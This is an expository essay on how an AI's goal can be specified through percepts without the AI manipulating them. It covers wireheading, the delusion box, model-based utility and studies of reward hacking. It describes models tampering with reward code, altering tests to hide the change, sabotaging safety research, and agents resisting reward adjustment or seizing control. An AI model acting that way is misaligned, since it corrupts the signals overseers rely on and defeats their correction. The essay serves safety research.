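# Specifying an AI's goal through sensory experience without letting it manipulate the experience

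## Why an agent's goal has to be defined through experience

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is a language model that edits the files on someone's computer. People who build an agent normally want it to achieve something in the world, such as clean floors, but the agent can't directly observe whether the floors are clean. It has only camera images, bumper readings and perhaps a signal from its owner, so the designers have to define its goal in terms of these. This does little harm when the agent is weak, but a capable agent may find it easier to change the images, the signal or the owner's opinion than to clean the floor. AI safety researchers have studied this problem under several names, including wireheading, reward tampering and environmental goals, and it remains open.

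### The loop between agent and environment

The usual model divides time into steps. At each step the environment delivers a percept, which is everything the agent receives through its inputs at that moment, and the agent responds with an action. The action changes the state of the environment, which produces the next percept. In reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by trial and error, part of the percept is a number called the reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever raised it. The ideal case is AIXI, a formal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits its history so far and picks the action with the highest expected value of r_k + … + r_m, the sum of the rewards from the present step k to the last step m. This sum includes only rewards, so whether maximizing it gets any floors cleaned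 depends on how the environment produces those rewards.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing he does inside the game can affect the screen's wiring. But a real agent's camera, its cable and the memory chip that holds its reward are physical objects in the same world that the agent acts on, so its actions can alter its percepts directly.

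This is why *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent's input. Textbook theory has only one reward because it assumes the designer can attach the right number to every state of the world. In practice, a chain of sensors, software and people produces the number, and the two rewards agree only while that chain works as the designer expected.

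Some theorists have proposed agents that value states of the world directly instead of rewards. But Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the programmers of such an agent must specify what kind of object a world-state is, a prior probability for each possible goal over such states, and a model of how observations bear on which goal is correct. Nobody knows how to write these down for a rich environment. An agent that learns its own model of the world also ends up with internal variables that its designers did not choose, so they can't say in advance which one represents a clean floor. They can only indicate the goal by showing examples, pressing buttons or giving labels, all of which reach the agent as percepts.

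### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the MIRI agenda, gives a simple example in *Environmental goals*, written for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The designer wants the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a human observer keeps an eye on the plate. Each time she sees an apricot there, she presses a button that sends the agent a reward signal. As long as she presses the button exactly when a real apricot is there, learning to turn the signal on is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate.

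Yudkowsky names four ways in which this can stop being true:

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- It gains control of the physical button.
- It changes the relation between the button and the percept, so that the signal no longer means that somebody pressed.
- It gains control of the input channel itself and writes the signal there directly.

He treats all four as one problem. The designer trains the agent to produce a percept and assumes there is only one effective way to do so. But the percept itself doesn't rule out other ways, and a more capable agent has more of them available.

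A sensory goal is one that certain percepts satisfy, however they come about, while an environmental goal is one that only a state of the world outside the agent's inputs can satisfy. The MIRI agenda based a research topic on this distinction. The topic, "generalizable environmental goals", is how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment when the training data consist of sensory proxies for it. Taylor and colleagues use a sandwich as an example. Humans place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or a person in the room presses a button whenever there is food. Suppose the system can produce an object that weighs the same as a sandwich and looks like one from the angles of both the camera and the person. The training data don't favour real food over this object, because every reading is the same for both.

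### The example as a causal graph

It helps to draw the apricot case as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The main chain is

apricot on plate → observer's belief → button → reward percept

and another arrow runs from the apricot to the camera image. The agent receives only the reward percept and the image. The apricot, the belief and the state of the button are latent causes: facts in the world that produce percepts but that the agent doesn't observe. The designer cares about the first variable in the chain, and training acts through the last.

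In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues define causal influence by what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Such an intervention, written do(…), replaces the mechanism that normally determines that variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose that an apricot lies on the plate half the time and that the observer never errs. Anyone who sees the button go down can then be certain there is an apricot, so P(apricot | button down) = 1. If a robot arm holds the button down instead, P(apricot | do(button down)) = 0.5, because pressing the button doesn't change what is on the plate. Working out this difference requires the direction of the causal arrows as well as the observed frequencies, and an agent that has only ever watched apricots and rewards arrive together has seen only the frequencies.

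A counterfactual goes back to one particular occasion and changes something about it. Say that the apricot is on the plate and the reward has arrived. Would the reward have arrived without the apricot? To answer, one first uses what happened to infer the background conditions, then sets the apricot to absent, then works out the rest of the chain. If nothing was touching the button, the answer is no. If the arm was already resting on it, the answer is yes, although the apricot and the percept are the same in both cases. What the designer wanted all along was a reward that depends on the apricot in this sense. (The method has a price: Hammond and colleagues note that it requires deterministic mechanisms, which are often hard to establish in practice.)

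The four failures are now easy to place. On the intended route, the agent's action influences the apricot and everything else follows. A fake apricot is an arrow from the action to the observer's belief that bypasses the apricot. Seizing the button, or the input channel, adds an arrow further along. In the remaining case the action alters the mechanism by which the button produces the percept. Each of these is tampering, that is, changing the link between the world and the percepts or reports that are supposed to reveal it. (A report is a person's statement, label or button press about what they experienced or want.)

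Everitt and colleagues derive a test from such graphs. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to the reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. In the apricot graph, the belief, the button and the percept all lie on such a path. They would do so even for a perfectly honest agent, since putting a real apricot on the plate also changes what the observer believes and makes her press the button. A designer therefore can't forbid the agent to influence these variables without also forbidding the task.

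### A toy problem

On Arbital, Yudkowsky turns the story into a problem that someone could in principle program, though he offered it as an untested proposal. The problem has the following variables, each at a time step t.

| Variable | Role | In the apricot story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E₁ | the intended goal | a real apricot is on the plate |
| E₂ … Eₘ | other facts that vary during training | the lighting, where the plate stands |
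| Eₘ₊₁ … Eₙ | facts that stay at zero during training | a fake apricot, a weight on the button |
| S | main percept, a complicated function of E | the camera image |
| A | the agent's action, which affects E at the next step | movements of a robot arm |
| R | reward percept, a simple signal that depends on E and A | the signal from the button |

During training, a restriction keeps the agent's actions within a narrow range. If an action is a list of numbers, the restriction might keep each number between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the agent can't make any of Eₘ₊₁ … Eₙ non-zero, so R = E₁ and the reward measures the goal perfectly. Then the range widens, and some non-zero values of Eₘ₊₁ … Eₙ produce reward even when E₁ is 0. They produce it more often than apricots do. Yudkowsky expects an agent trained by current methods to make apricots while the range is narrow and to switch to the easier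 interventions once it widens.

More data from the training phase would not distinguish "bring about R" from "bring about E₁", because both goals require the same actions at every step of that phase. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) proves a more general version of this for an idealized agent. If we send a reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

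Something similar happens in language models. A model that follows its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. The copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of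 the time. Further training on rewards therefore seems to have made this model more inclined to follow the grader, though acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards is still very different from taking control of the channel that delivers its score.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closer to the apricot case. They ran language models in small grid worlds designed in 2017 for safety experiments. In one, the agent's job is to water tomatoes, but standing on a particular tile makes every tomato look watered, which raises the observed reward. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with an agent exploiting its observation channel, but it doesn't prove that the model planned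 to do so, since the prompts never told the models what the task was.

### Why a second signal does not settle it

Adding an alarm does not solve the problem. Suppose another signal, Q, comes on when the agent has obtained its last reward by a fake route, and we penalize the agent whenever this happens. Q is also a percept at the end of a causal chain, with its own sensor, cable and perhaps its own observer, so the agent could learn to interfere with it too. Arbital's version of the toy problem therefore requires the agent's range of action to eventually grow wide enough to interfere with Q, since keeping Q permanently out of reach would assume the difficulty away. The same rule applies to the camera, because a capable agent could put a television screen in front of it. If some part of the image S tracked the apricot no matter what the agent did, the agent could pass the test by learning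 to optimize that part.

Adding more sensors postpones the failure. According to the MIRI agenda, ever more elaborate sensor systems are unlikely to keep up with highly capable agents, so the agenda calls for a goal under which fooling all the sensors at once would score badly even if the agent found a way to do it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) has since provided four text datasets for studying this situation. They contain examples where every measurement indicates success, and the task is to identify the ones in which the outcome really occurred. Using labelled examples of cheating has a related limit. Abram Demski argues in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that designers can't list all the tricks ahead of time, particularly if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier that recognizes tricks stays fixed.

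Q might still be useful in training. Yudkowsky suggests widening the agent's range of action repeatedly, with Q on for the first few widenings and off for the later ones, to see whether the agent has learned a general habit of leaving R alone. To count as a success, the agent must also get better at producing apricots as its range grows, which rules out freezing its learning. He has doubts about the approach, though, because an agent trained this way may have learned to avoid only its own interference. If a stranger began tampering with the button, Yudkowsky would put more trust in an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its rewards.

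### Where a defence can act

The designer can intervene in that comparison by changing what the goal refers to, and can try to make it a variable near the start of the causal chain, so that a percept is only evidence about it. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes this approach with the example of a teacher who shows an AI a strawberry and means the fruit that caused the image, not the arrangement of pixels.

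An agent that treats percepts as evidence can still corrupt that evidence, so a designer may also restrict which evidence counts. If only button presses from before the agent's first action help to define the goal, the agent can't change the goal by holding the button down afterwards. A different rule would also count later presses that the agent had no part in causing.

The remaining option is to change what the agent is motivated to influence. The agent can still reach the button and the button's signal still counts, but the designer sets up the agent's calculations so that it expects no gain from pressing it. In one method that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent evaluates every future with its current reward function, so it gives a plan to replace that function no credit for the rewards the replacement would produce.

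## Agents whose goal is a pattern of percepts

In the simplest specification, the designer writes a function that scores the agent's inputs without referring to the outside world. The agent takes whatever actions it expects to raise the score. AIXI works this way, with the sum of its rewards as the score. A sum is a crude measure, because a jammed reward button can produce the same total as a year of presses the agent earned. A designer might hope that a score drawing finer distinctions between inputs would remove the incentive to fake them.

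### Scoring a whole history

Suppose the agent will receive m percepts, o₁ … oₘ, and let U assign a number between 0 and 1 to every possible sequence of them. The expected utility of a plan π is

EU(π) = Σ P(o₁ … oₘ | π) · U(o₁ … oₘ)

where the sum runs over all sequences, and P is the agent's estimate of how likely the plan is to produce each one. AIXI is the special case in which U adds up the rewards (scaled to fit the range). A designer who is free to choose any U can ask for much more than a high total. The camera has to show an apricot whenever the button signal arrives, say, and the shadows in the image have to move with the time of day.

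None of this removes the incentive, because the plan affects expected utility only through P. Two plans that make the same percepts equally likely have the same expected utility, whatever else they do to the room. If the agent can feed itself a percept sequence of its choice, with probability p of success, it will pick the sequence o* with the highest utility, so faking is worth at least p · U(o*). With p = 0.95 and U(o*) = 1, faking beats every honest plan worth less than 0.95. A stricter U may make the problem worse, because real apricots rot and human observers take holidays, while a recording can match exactly what U rewards.

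U could also take the agent's actions as an input and give lower scores to histories that look like tampering. The designer then has to recognize tampering from motor commands and images alone, but the same movement of a robot arm can reach for the plate in one room and the button in another. As Demski argued, nobody can list all the tricks ahead of time.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this opportunity a standard form. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the real task is, and a "delusion box" that sits between it and the agent's inputs. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment as usual, while the other is a small program, d, that the box runs. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

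o = d(oᵉ)

At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as the argument needs.

They then ask which agents would use the box. All four of their candidates are variations on AIXI and differ in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
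| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward contained in its percepts | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined by its percepts, as early as possible | Yes, to display the percepts that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | the number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | how much its history narrows down the possible environments | Not consistently, because its own fabrications teach it nothing |

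We can calculate how sure the reinforcement-learning agent can be that there is a box before it must switch to using it. Let p be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Its expected average reward is at least p · 1 if it uses the box, and at most p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1 if it declines, where the last term allows for perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may do so sooner. If the average reward from honest work is 0.5, being two-thirds sure is enough. If it is 0.9, the agent may not use the box until it is about 91% sure.

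The goal-seeking agent can switch far earlier. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if the real task takes l steps and the box can show success in k percepts, it uses the box once p exceeds 2^(k − l). For a task of eleven steps whose success fits in a single percept, the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so the agent will try the box even when it thinks the box almost certainly doesn't exist.

A prediction-seeking agent makes errors while it works out which environment it is in, and it makes many if the environment is complex. It makes fewer if it learns only that the environment contains some box. It then programs a monotonous input and predicts it perfectly from then on. A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, seeks observations that eliminate hypotheses, and a signal it wrote itself can at most confirm that the box works. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the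 true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent is little help to a designer who wants an apricot on a plate, because it would put one there only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

What the reinforcement-learning agent does is usually called wireheading. In a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, rats pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy for this when the agent has a reward signal, and a looser one for the other agents. A reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world accurately, whereas goal-seeking and prediction-seeking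 agents have to overwrite their observations and so blind themselves.

An agent that can still observe the outside world can protect the setup that gives it reward. Ring and Orseau extend the model so that the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and consider a case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and has the box output zero. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward at every step as long as its program stays intact. They argue that in this case the best reward-maximizing policy is also the best policy for an agent whose sole goal is to survive. A wireheaded agent might therefore pay close attention to anyone able to switch off the box. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments rather than proofs.

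### Judging the future by the present utility function

An obvious response is to have the agent compute the score instead of the environment. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) contrasted agents that maximize reward with what he called observation-utility maximizers. A reward maximizer predicts the reward it will receive and acts to make it large, whereas an observation-utility maximizer uses its own current utility function to score every history it might bring about.

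If both agents are offered a patch that makes all future scores come out as 1, the reward maximizer accepts because it foresees a run of perfect scores. The observation-utility agent foresees a history in which it sits idle and no apricots appear. It declines because its current utility function gives that history a low score. The higher score that its future self would compute does not affect the decision.

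In Dewey's design, one component calculates the utility and passes it to another that selects the actions. The second component would be a reward maximizer, with the first as its rewarder, if it planned ahead to make the first output large numbers. Instead, the agent compares plans using the first component's current output, so no plan scores higher by altering that component later. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves a version of this for agents that can choose their own successor program. Such an agent never has to replace its program if it switches only for a strict improvement, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and the environment can't read or write the program. A real computer wouldn't meet the last condition.

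But Dewey's proposal protects the scoring function, not its input. If U takes a history of percepts, the agent can leave U unchanged and still feed it a false history. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, has a fixed utility function that it never considers changing, yet it uses the delusion box. The patch in the previous example failed because it would have left no apricots in the agent's view, so a patch that came with a convincing film of apricots would have passed.

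Dewey then proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observation how much weight to give each. The designer doesn't have to write down the right one, but the agent has a new reason to interfere with its observations, because they now determine its goal.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's own proposal is to change what the utility function reads. His agent first spends a training period learning a model of its environment, which includes variables that it can't observe directly. It then switches to a utility function over the variables in that model. In a slightly simplified notation, the utility of a history h is

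u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is the learned model, z is a possible state of the model's hidden variables, and u_q scores that state. The percepts now affect the score through the probabilities that they give to the hidden states.

In the simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples, a hidden bit, s, keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent normally sees s on a display, but it has a switch that makes the display show any value it chooses. It earns 1 whenever its previous action matched the current value of s. By watching the display, it can be certain of s on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the switch on, it loses track of s and its average falls to 0.5.

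If we changed one word of the goal so that the agent was rewarded for matching the display, the result would reverse. The agent could turn the switch on, set the display to its latest guess, and get a reward of 1 at every step.

| What the action has to match | Average with the switch off | Average with the switch on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the display | 0.875 | 1 |
| the hidden bit | 0.875 | 0.5 |

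The agent can find out by experiment that the hidden bit is separate from the display. If it turns the switch on for a step or two and then off again, the display goes back to the value it had before. Something other than the display must have stored that value, so any adequate model needs another variable. In Hibbard's more elaborate example, the agent sees two bits that run through a cycle of seven patterns. Two bits can't produce a cycle of seven, and the cycle resumes at the right point after an interruption, so the agent infers a third bit that it never sees. Its utility depends on guessing that bit. The cycle has a 1% chance of being disturbed at each step, so the agent has to keep watching, and Hibbard proves that it will leave the switch off.

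Hibbard explains why the impossibility that Ring and Orseau found doesn't apply to his utility function, even though it is still a function of the agent's history. Their agents compute utility from observations alone, while his also use the record of actions. An agent that remembers turning the switch on knows that the display is now uninformative. The designer doesn't have to list such actions, because the learned model already predicts how each action affects the observations.

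It is unclear how far this generalizes. Hibbard claims only that two examples show the approach can work, and he has no theorem for a broad class of agents. His general explanation is that the agent gains by sharpening its estimates and so needs to keep observing. This is true of his examples because both goals are guessing games. If the agent instead wants the hidden bit to be 1, knowing the bit's value is useful only if it helps the agent choose better actions. An agent that can't affect the bit has no reason to fake the display or to look at it. Hibbard himself notes a related exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to make predictions.

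He also assumes that the designer can describe the goal in a way that picks out the right variable in a model that doesn't exist yet. In the examples a short phrase is enough, such as "the environment variable that is observed". For the real world he imagines a goal like "John Smith is healthy", which the agent would match against its model using names, descriptions and pictures. The description might match nothing, or several things. He leaves the matching algorithm to other research.

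Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea on a more general footing and in doing so found a gap in it. They divide the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and a function d that describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward on its way in. If utility depends on š alone, then the expected utility of an action is

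V(a) = Σ P(š | a) · u(š)

and d drops out. An agent with such a utility function gains nothing by altering its sensors for their own sake.

But sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that is a perfectly good function of the world's state and whose value is the reward that comes out of the sensor. An agent with this function wants a world where the sensor is stuck at 1. So it isn't enough to define utility over states of the world; the function also has to ignore the part of the state that makes up the sensors, and this is hard to check when the agent's representation is a neural network that nobody can read. An agent that learns its utility function from rewards also runs into the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, since no reward it receives can rule this function out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its starting probability may be too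 small to matter, but they don't prove this. (Hibbard told them that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument covers both.)

Yampolskiy surveyed this literature in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013). Many of its contributors believed that rational machines would choose not to wirehead, but he concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain capability. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard still defended model-based utility as the answer to self-delusion. He treated it as a separate problem that an agent might alter the people whose values define its utility.

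### Rewards grounded in experience

Mainstream reinforcement learning adopted little of this. Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. If it holds, designers only need to find the right signal, and a prominent 2025 essay proposed taking that signal from the world.

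In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. They object to rewards from a human rater who judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards that measure what actually happens. An agent helping a user get fitter would be rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and one helping a user learn Spanish would be rewarded based on exam results. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's request, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct the network over time. Silver and Sutton see a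 safety advantage in an adjustable reward, because people who noticed an agent causing concern could change its reward before a mistake became a catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied the same year in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He takes seriously the prediction that agents of this kind could become very powerful, so the plan for their rewards worries him. He thinks the rewards Silver and Sutton describe would produce agents with no real concern for the user, who would matter to them only as a source of measurements and approval. He also rejects the idea that adjusting the reward later would fix this, because a capable agent could foresee the adjustment and would have reason to prevent it, or to keep the user from noticing that anything was wrong. He considers how to design a reward function that avoids this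 outcome an open research problem, and thinks the essay neglects it.

The two sides use "grounded" to address different questions. Silver and Sutton ask where useful training information comes from, and a measured heart rate does carry information that a rater's guess doesn't. Byrnes asks what an agent would want after training on that information. A heart rate reaches the agent as a number from a watch, and an exam result as an entry in a database, so a goal of maximizing either is still a sensory goal. Reported satisfaction is also a percept, and the user's mind is one of its causes. The proposal makes it harder to earn rewards by merely impressing a rater, but it has no equivalent of Hibbard's hidden bit. Byrnes's prediction also assumes that training on a reward produces an agent that cares about something close to that reward.

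### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged a strong form of this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). AIXI and Ring and Orseau's agents maximize reward by definition, because their equations say so. A trained neural network has no such equation inside it. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the reward R enters through the rule that updates the network's parameters θ:

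Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the network gives to action a after history h, and α sets the step size. An action that came before a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The rule doesn't require the network to represent R, let alone have it as a goal. In Turner's view, rewards shape the network's habits of computation, and what the agent ends up valuing depends on which habits led to reward during training.

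In the apricot example, this leads to a different prediction from Ring and Orseau's. If an agent has only ever earned reward by fetching apricots, the rule has strengthened fetching but not pressing the button, which the agent has never done itself. The agent may later understand that pressing the button would produce reward and still not be interested, just as a person can know that a drug would be pleasant and not take it. Turner concludes that reinforcement learning won't by default produce agents that care intrinsically and primarily about reward.

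The argument leaves two ways a trained agent could still end up pursuing its reward. It might stumble on tampering during training, and the rule would then strengthen tampering as it does any other behavior that increases reward. Or it might face so many different tasks that working out what the scorer will reward becomes its most useful habit. The idealized agent in the proof by Cohen and colleagues has this habit from the start, because it forms hypotheses about what produces its reward and plans accordingly. Experiments are needed to determine how closely trained networks resemble this agent.

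In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether an older generation of language models would go from minor gaming to tampering with their reward. They trained a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the early tasks it could win by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested it on a task it had never trained on, where it had access to the code that computed its reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not trained on the series never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. So a model can tamper with its reward without ever having been rewarded for tampering,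 which counts against a simple reading of Turner. But the tampering was rare, even though the researchers had designed the training series to encourage it.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used realistic conditions. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments that they knew were vulnerable, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. The automatic scorers in these environments check whether a program passes its tests. The model learned to get passing scores without solving the problems, and began to misbehave on unrelated evaluations at about the same point. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

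The training rewarded the cheating, so that fits either view, but the sabotage earned no reward and is harder to explain as pursuit of it. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, even though the scorer had rewarded the same behaviour in both cases. This is also close to what Turner would predict, because the rewards would strengthen whatever was going on in the network when it cheated, and the instruction had changed what that was.

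The strongest contrary evidence comes from the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, in which further training seems to have made o3 more inclined to follow its grader. The late checkpoint followed a preference that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a set of tricks. Turner's mechanism can also explain this, if thinking about the grader had often led to higher reward and training had therefore strengthened it. But in that case a designer can't rely on his conclusion to rule out reward-seeking. The update rule doesn't require a network to care about its score, but some networks seem to move toward caring about it when their training is varied enough.

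## Identifying the cause behind a report

Hibbard's agent left its display alone because its goal already referred to the hidden bit behind the display. A designer who wants a strawberry on a plate can rarely describe that goal in a way that will pick out the right variable in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Instead, she has examples and a person to label them. Each label is the result of a chain of causes, and the agent has to work out which part of the chain the label refers to.

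### Two users and a button

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, considers an AI whose task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. Two people teach it. User1 chooses objects and puts them on the pedestal, while User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees something that looks like a strawberry. The chain behind a typical label is

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it over → strawberry on pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → button

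The designers want the AI to learn "strawberry on pedestal". Other concepts separate the training examples about as well, such as "object from a strawberry farm", "object that User2 takes for a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". After training, the AI can bring its own objects into the room, including ones that fit some of these concepts but not others. A good plastic strawberry fits "object that User2 takes for a strawberry". A small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it fits only "whatever gets the button pressed".

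Yudkowsky argues that careful training works against identifying the strawberry as the cause of the label, even though the strawberry is what User2 was trying to label. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither facts about strawberries nor facts about User2's beliefs explain that label. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, an AI has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. Likewise, if a few convincing fakes get into the training set, the best predictor of the labels includes a model of what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry.

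A concept about a late step in the causal chain, such as the button press, can take into account every earlier step, including whether the object is red and covered in seeds. A concept about the strawberry leaves out the later steps, so if the AI understands the whole chain, the most accurate concept will always be the one about the button.

The failure may also appear only after deployment. An AI might understand fruit long before it understands User2, and until then "strawberry" is its best predictor of the labels. The designers test it, find that it fetches strawberries, and deploy it. As it learns more about people, it gains a better predictor of the old labels, and its goal may shift to that predictor without any change in the training data.

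### The price of User2's mistakes

How strongly the labels favour a model of User2 depends on how many labels there are and how many of them are wrong. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the AI has 1,000 labels, 2% of them are errors, and only a model of User2 predicts which ones. A standard way to compare two concepts is to add up the bits needed to describe the concept and the bits needed to reproduce the labels once the concept is known. The concept with the smaller total wins. (This is equivalent to using a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of description.)

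With "real strawberry", the AI must record separately where the labels depart from the concept. At an error rate e, this costs an average of

H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits per label. For e = 0.02 it comes to 0.141 bits, or about 141 bits for the whole set. "What User2 labels as a strawberry" has no such cost, because it predicts the errors too, but it needs a description of User2. The simpler concept therefore wins only while the model of User2 costs more than 141 extra bits.

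| Number of labels | Cost of ignoring 2% errors | Cost of ignoring 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 bits | 11 bits |
| 100,000 | 14,100 bits | 1,140 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 1,410,000 bits | 114,000 bits |

In plain text, 141 bits is about 18 characters, which is too short to describe anyone's habits of perception. But 14,100 bits is most of a page, and the figure grows with the number of labels. Collecting more data therefore makes this problem worse, though it normally fixes a badly learned concept. Careful labelling helps. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the AI needs about twelve times as many labels before a given model of User2 saves more bits than it takes to describe.

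The calculation assumes that the AI has to describe User2 from scratch. An AI that has already learned a lot about people for other reasons only has to point to the relevant part of what it knows. If pointing to User2's judgement takes 50 bits more than pointing to strawberries, about 350 labels are enough to favour User2's judgement. But only predictable mistakes count towards this. If User2's finger slips at random, no concept predicts the error, so the error favours none of them.

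### Experiments that can only go one way

Even with no errors, the concepts would fit the labels equally well. An AI that notices this could run an experiment to tell them apart, but the experiment would interfere with the labeling process that was supposed to show it what the designers meant. For example, if the AI puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and User2 presses the button, it has new evidence that the labels were about her belief. If it then presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it gets another positive label, which is evidence that the labels were about the button.

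Cohen and colleagues built their 2022 argument around this asymmetry. To separate it from human error, they imagine a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know how its environment works, so it has to learn what its reward depends on. Its experience so far supports two models equally well. In the "distal" (far away) model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera records.

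In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could find out which model is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is false. No version of this experiment could have refuted the proximal model, because the agent receives only what the camera sees. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number in front of the camera.

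A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows when the experiment is worth running. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, and the experiment takes ten steps during which the agent earns nothing, so it gives up a reward of 5. If the proximal model is right, the agent can earn 1 on every later step instead of 0.5. With a million steps ahead, it would gain nearly 500,000, so it should run the experiment if it thinks the proximal model has more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. With only twenty steps ahead, it would gain at most 5, which is no more than the reward it gave up.

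### The six assumptions

In the 2022 paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would go far beyond holding up a piece of paper and would leave no energy or control for us. A camera can break, and people can take the paper away, so an agent that wants to see a 1 forever can always use more energy and control to guard against such events. The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defended one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

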